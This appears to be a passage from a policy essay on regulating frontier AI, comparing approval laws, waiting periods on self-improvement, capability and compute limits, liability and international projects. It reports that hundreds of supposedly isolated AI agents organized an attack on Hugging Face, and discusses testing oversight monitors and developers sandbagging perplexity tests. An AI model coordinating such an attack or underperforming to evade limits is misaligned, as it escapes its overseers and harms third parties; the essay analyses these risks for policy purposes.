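A draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in the autumn was weaker. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a version in which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to decide what developers must plan for and report, but they are much harder to satisfy as a condition for blocking a model. A model with a 2% chance of helping someone start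 a pandemic within five years poses a significant risk, but a court might not call that risk imminent.

The draft also let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but a developer could still hire a different evaluator the next time. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, and argues that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates objected, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

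Even a strong approval law would leave developers with much of their incentive to race. If every model spends 60 days in review, a developer that is a month ahead before review is still a month ahead after it. A demanding standard would reduce the incentive more, because a developer gains little by finishing first if its model can't pass, and safety research becomes a way to get ahead. But the June framework mainly controls deployment, so a developer waiting for approval could use the model to build the next one. Amodei's November proposals would close that gap. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, they include risk assessments whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and a power to block internal training.

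### How aircraft approval drifted back to Boeing

The FAA must approve the design of a new airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed those employees itself.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after its European competitor Airbus started selling a more fuel-efficient plane. The MAX's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't know how powerful the final version was. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

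The Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that the FAA began by delegating about a third of the plane's certification plans to Boeing and ended by delegating nearly nine tenths. A House investigation found a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who worked on the FAA's behalf perceived possible undue pressure.

Each step had a sensible reason. Boeing's engineers knew the plane best, and waiting for the FAA's smaller staff to check the work could delay a product that already faced competition from Airbus. An AI agency would face the same temptation to delegate, with fewer experts. Its staff might start by running every test, then let developers run the routine ones, then let developers decide which tests were routine.

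Delegation has also worked well for a long time. American passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed many people, while manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work. Delegation works best for wings, engines and other parts whose failures engineers understand. MCAS was new, and its makers hadn't fully explained it. Frontier models pose a similar problem, because developers produce new ones every few months and don't fully understand them.

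Foreign regulators provided a useful check on the FAA when China and the European Union grounded the Boeing 737 MAX first. A second agency with its own access to frontier models could similarly catch problems that the first had stopped looking for.

### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's November essay goes beyond approval and proposes a speed limit. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one without human involvement.

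If researchers must wait 75 days to use a new model, the next model is delayed by less than 75 days, because they can keep working with the old one. Suppose the next model would take 120 days to develop with the old model's help, and the new model makes the work go 1.5 times as fast. Without a wait, the work takes 80 days. With the wait, researchers do 75 days of work at the old speed and finish the remaining 45 days of work in 30, for a total of 105 days, which is a delay of 25 days.

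More generally, if the new model makes research *k* times as fast, a wait of *W* days delays the research by *W*(1 − 1/*k*) days, provided the wait ends before the research does.

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 75-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 day | 7 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 25 days |
| 3 times as fast | 9 days | 50 days |
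| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 68 days |

The rule therefore has little effect while AI gives researchers modest help, and a much larger one when AI does most of the research, which is when Amodei thinks a limit is needed. But the delay can't exceed the wait, however fast the models improve, so the agency's power to extend the wait matters more than its initial length.

Anthropic's unilateral 14-day wait is mostly a trial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to pressure from investors and the race. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate self-improvement from loss of control. Six 14-day waits would then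 delay loss of control by 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. If researchers kept working with the old model during the waits, and the new one made them 1.5 times as fast, the delay would be about 28 days.

Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei wants the longer wait to bind everyone. But a wait of the same length for everyone wouldn't change the order of the race. A developer 30 days ahead of its rival would start and end its wait 30 days earlier, then have the faster help to itself for 30 days, as it would without the rule.

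In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposes that the developer with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else gets access to it. Howard writes that the frontier then can't advance "by definition", but a rival could advance it by using the leader's model to build a better one. Developers would also have a reason to hide their best model or keep it ranked second. Howard opposes slowing AI self-improvement and offers the rule to people who say they want to slow it.

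### Checking that developers wait

An inspector checking whether a company is observing a waiting period has to know what thousands of employees and AI agents are doing with a model inside it. Amodei concedes that self-improvement is a broad spectrum. Anthropic has for years used its models for ordinary jobs such as writing code to filter training data, and a law would have to state which of those jobs must stop.

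Embedded evaluators could sample the new model's logs, and developers could keep the model on computers that the capability teams can't reach. Some evasions would still be hard to catch. Anthropic's wait starts when training ends, so a developer under a similar law could delay declaring a model finished and use an unfinished version in the meantime. It could also use the new model to train a smaller one to help with the research. A developer that improved its models in many small steps might never produce one with "significantly greater capabilities".

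Anthropic's own version lets researchers use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. This exemption is useful because AI can already do some of that work well. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar five to seven days. But a model that can propose and test hypotheses about safety can do the same for capabilities, and some results serve both. For example, a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning makes the model both safer and more capable.

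### Limits on how capable AI may become

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, instead of how fast it improves. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Amodei's fifth principle would similarly block training or deployment of models whose safety and security hadn't kept up with their capabilities.

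Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty. OpenAI does suggest a measure, perplexity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the same measure a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

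A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

If a model gives each correct piece a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. A better model that gives each one a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Developers can measure perplexity continuously and long before release, which makes it suitable for setting a limit on training.

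The result depends on which text is used for the test, however. OpenAI's published scores were measured on its own code, which it is unlikely to share with its rivals, so a common limit would need a secret text held by a neutral body. That body would also have to deal with an unusual kind of cheating, in which developers could train a model to predict the test text badly. Developers normally want their models to do well on tests, but a limit would give them a reason to make their models look worse than they are.

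Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous. Reinforcement learning, better tools and more computing time can all make a model more capable at a task without improving its predictions of text. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the underlying model's perplexity would have been the same with only one agent.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A regulator could test this by planting misbehaviour in a developer's systems and counting how often the monitors caught it. Catching 990 out of 1,000 cases would be good evidence that the monitors can catch the kinds of misbehaviour the testers had thought of, but much weaker evidence that they can catch new kinds a model invents.

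A capability limit would change the race more than a waiting period would, because rivals could catch up with a leader that had reached the limit. Developers would then compete to be the first to prove that their safeguards work. That could draw money and talent into safety, as long as the regulator could resist pressure from a company with billions of dollars depending on a quick decision.

### Counting computation instead

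Limits on computation are easier to check than limits on capability, because large training runs need many specialized chips. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The United States and China would lead a coalition that located existing chips, tracked new ones from the factory, and monitored any collection of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s.

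At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster couldn't quickly break the ban. Restricting chips would not be enough, because better methods can produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit some research into AI algorithms, although such research is much harder to detect than a data centre.

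The ban that Scher and colleagues propose starts at a tenth of the computation at which Anthropic's obligations would begin. It would have stopped the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Anthropic wants development to continue with checks, and Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". Scher and colleagues want to stop development, perhaps for decades. They acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it doesn't exist.

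### Who would a threshold of 10²⁵ cover?

David Sacks's complaint about fixed costs depends partly on where a law sets its threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that 10²⁵ FLOPs is about a hundredth of the computation used to build the leading models, and that the rules would therefore reach companies with far less capable systems. In October, Sacks had warned that the draft bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

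He is right that 10²⁵ operations is a low threshold. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would need about 7 million hours to perform that many, which would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. Many start-ups can afford that. His criticism would be fair if the law had only this test, but under the June framework a developer must also meet a threshold of $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending. A start-up with $40 million in revenue would normally be exempt however much computation it used.

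The speed limits would burden small companies even less, because a waiting period would apply only to a model that advanced the frontier. A firm that adapts a two-year-old model for hospitals would not have to wait.

VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have the opposite worry about small downloadable models. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a capability test might eventually replace the threshold. That would be fairer to companies with large but harmless models. But many more companies would need testing to determine whether the law covers them, which would bring back the fixed costs Sacks describes.

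### Paying for harm

Liability can restrain developers without officials setting a limit in advance, by making developers pay for the harm their accidents cause to others. Suppose that $10 million of extra testing would lower the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. The testing would prevent $20 million of harm on average. A developer that never pays for accidents has no financial reason to do the testing, while one that expects to pay in full would save an average of $10 million by doing it.

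American courts usually ask whether a company was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care, or sold a defective product. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei favors keeping an approach based on fault. But negligence law has little effect on how fast companies develop AI. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that it encourages people to take care during a risky activity but doesn't discourage them from doing too much of it. A driver who obeys every rule pays nothing for the extra risk of driving twice as far. A court may ask whether a developer tested its model properly, but it will seldom ask whether the developer should have waited a year to build it. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, would give developers a reason to slow down as well as to take care.

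Neither liability rule works when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer has $200 billion in assets, and a $3 billion precaution would lower the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The precaution would prevent $20 billion of harm on average, but it would save the developer only $2 billion, because bankruptcy limits what the developer can lose. The developer is therefore better off without the precaution. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case.

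Even perfect liability would not remove the reward for winning the race. In Gan's model, removing the hazard externality alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. Liability that also covered the public's losses would reduce the risk more than Gan's result suggests, but only if the developer could still pay after a catastrophe.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making AI developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe bankrupts them. Courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. If a minor break-in revealed conduct with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the developer would pay about $1 billion on top of the actual loss. The court would have to estimate that chance, and expert witnesses could disagree about it by a factor of a hundred.

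### What insurers could add

A law could require developers to carry liability insurance, as drivers must. An insurer would charge a careless developer more and might inspect its systems before renewing the policy. The insurer would have a stronger reason to be strict than an auditor, because it would have to pay for accidents.

But insurers base their prices on past losses, and there are none from AI catastrophes. One flaw in a widely used model could also lead thousands of customers to file claims on the same day. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. A law that required more cover than insurers were willing to sell would in effect be a ban.

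Nuclear power offers a partial solution. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, each American reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator contributes, up to a total of about $16 billion. Beyond that, operators owe nothing, and Congress decides what to do. The Japanese government's estimate of the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident is roughly ten times that $16 billion.

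A similar fund for AI would be too small to cover the worst accidents, but it would give developers more reason to report reckless competitors and to support rules that bind everyone. A developer can now win customers when a rival has an accident. Under the fund, it would also have to pay part of the damages.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The attack did little damage, so an order to compensate Hugging Face would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size.

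The case could matter more for the information it uncovers. In a civil lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath. California could learn what OpenAI's staff expected the agents to do and who decided that the precautions were enough. OpenAI chose to let METR investigate, but it can't simply refuse a court. Some of what California learns may stay sealed to protect trade secrets.

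What OpenAI should have foreseen will also matter for other developers. Before July, a company could plausibly argue that nobody expected hundreds of supposedly isolated agents to organize an attack. Developers now know this can happen, so one that repeated the mistake would have a much weaker defence. But a court case like this can last several years, and leading developers replace their best models every few months.

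### Should following the rules protect a developer?

Developers might accept strict regulation more readily if it protected them from lawsuits. A company that had passed every required test would know that a jury couldn't later decide the tests were too easy. California's SB 813 would have offered this kind of bargain.

Anthropic's framework wouldn't give compliant developers immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption in their favour under other state laws, a position Amodei repeated in November. Mowshowitz strongly agrees, and adds that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned.

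American courts have ruled both ways on whether a regulator's approval protects a company from lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration has fully reviewed. A year later it allowed a patient to sue a drug company even though the same agency had approved the drug's warning label. In most other areas, complying with regulations is evidence that a company was careful, but it isn't conclusive.

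Shielding approved AI developers from all liability would be dangerous, as the 737 MAX shows. The FAA certified the plane without fully understanding its MCAS flight-control software. If certification had protected Boeing from lawsuits, the company would have benefited from the agency's ignorance. Frontier AI developers have an even larger knowledge advantage over their regulators, and their models change faster than regulations do. A narrower shield could cover only risks that the developer had fully disclosed and the regulator had examined. Developers would then have a reason to tell officials about dangers, whereas a complete shield would reward them for keeping quiet.

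### Government stakes in developers

A government could change AI companies' incentives to race by owning part of them. In the earlier two-firm example, A gains 18 by racing while B goes slowly, and B loses 38. A government that owned the same share of both firms would lose more on B than it gained on A, so it would want both to go slowly.

Owning shares doesn't by itself give the government any say over how fast a developer moves. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, which gave it a claim on the profits but no seat on the board. Two months earlier it had taken a "golden share" in US Steel, with a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. A golden share in every AI developer could let the government veto frontier training runs. The government would need the same knowledge as an approval agency, but could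 face fewer limits on how it used the veto.

Ordinary shares would also make the government richer when AI companies grew faster. A 10% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $150 billion at the price of its share offering. A safety delay that lowered the share price by 5% would cost the public $7.5 billion on paper, and officials would have to defend that loss. If the government owned part of only one developer, it might hold back only the others.

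Safety can suffer when one office both earns money from an industry and polices it. The US Minerals Management Service collected billions of dollars a year from offshore oil and gas while also overseeing drilling safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the government split the agency so that different officials did the two jobs.

### One national project

A government could end the race between its own developers by merging them, and its officials could then see every internal model. A US president would probably need Congress to approve this, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authorization from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for any property it takes, and Anthropic alone is worth more than the annual American defence budget.

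The merged project could also go faster. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips in use at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. The government's reason for creating the project would determine whether that computing power went into safety research or one enormous training run. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence first.

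Putting all of this under one authority also risks concentrating too much power. Amodei writes that AI may soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". A leader who wanted to seize power used to need soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse unlawful orders, but an automated army might obey them. Altman and Brockman see commercial competition as one protection against this danger, though the company they run benefits from that argument.

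A secret government project would probably also have fewer outside critics than Anthropic or OpenAI has now. METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic's risk report, but an evaluator with a security clearance might go to prison for publicly disputing a classified one.

A single national project would still be racing other countries. The Manhattan Project had no American competitor, yet the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test and with help from stolen designs. China is much closer behind in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A slow national project would face the same deadline, and its existence might persuade China to build one too.

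### An international laboratory

Several countries could instead build the most advanced AI together. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose giving a single international institution the exclusive right to develop it and banning such work everywhere else. Members would share the results, so none would need to build it before the others.

The usual model for a joint AI laboratory is CERN, the European physics laboratory, which 12 countries founded in 1954 and whose members contribute roughly according to their national income. But CERN never had to stop anyone else from building a particle accelerator. Without a ban on AI development elsewhere, a joint AI laboratory would be one more competitor, and enforcing the ban would require the same chip tracking and inspections as the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. The Council on Foreign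 Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes even a coordinated slowdown as extremely complex arms control.

Large international projects also tend to be slow. The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect to start research in 2034. Slowness might be welcome at first if the aim is to pace AI development. But a member that lost patience could leave with what its scientists had learned and restart its own programme.

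Scher and colleagues would prefer that development stop altogether. They argue that nobody knows how to make superintelligence share human values, and that an international body wouldn't know either. A joint laboratory would remove the pressure to cut corners, but its scientists would still have to solve that problem before going ahead.

The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could have used a veto to protect itself or others after breaking the rules. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, wanted the American bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto.
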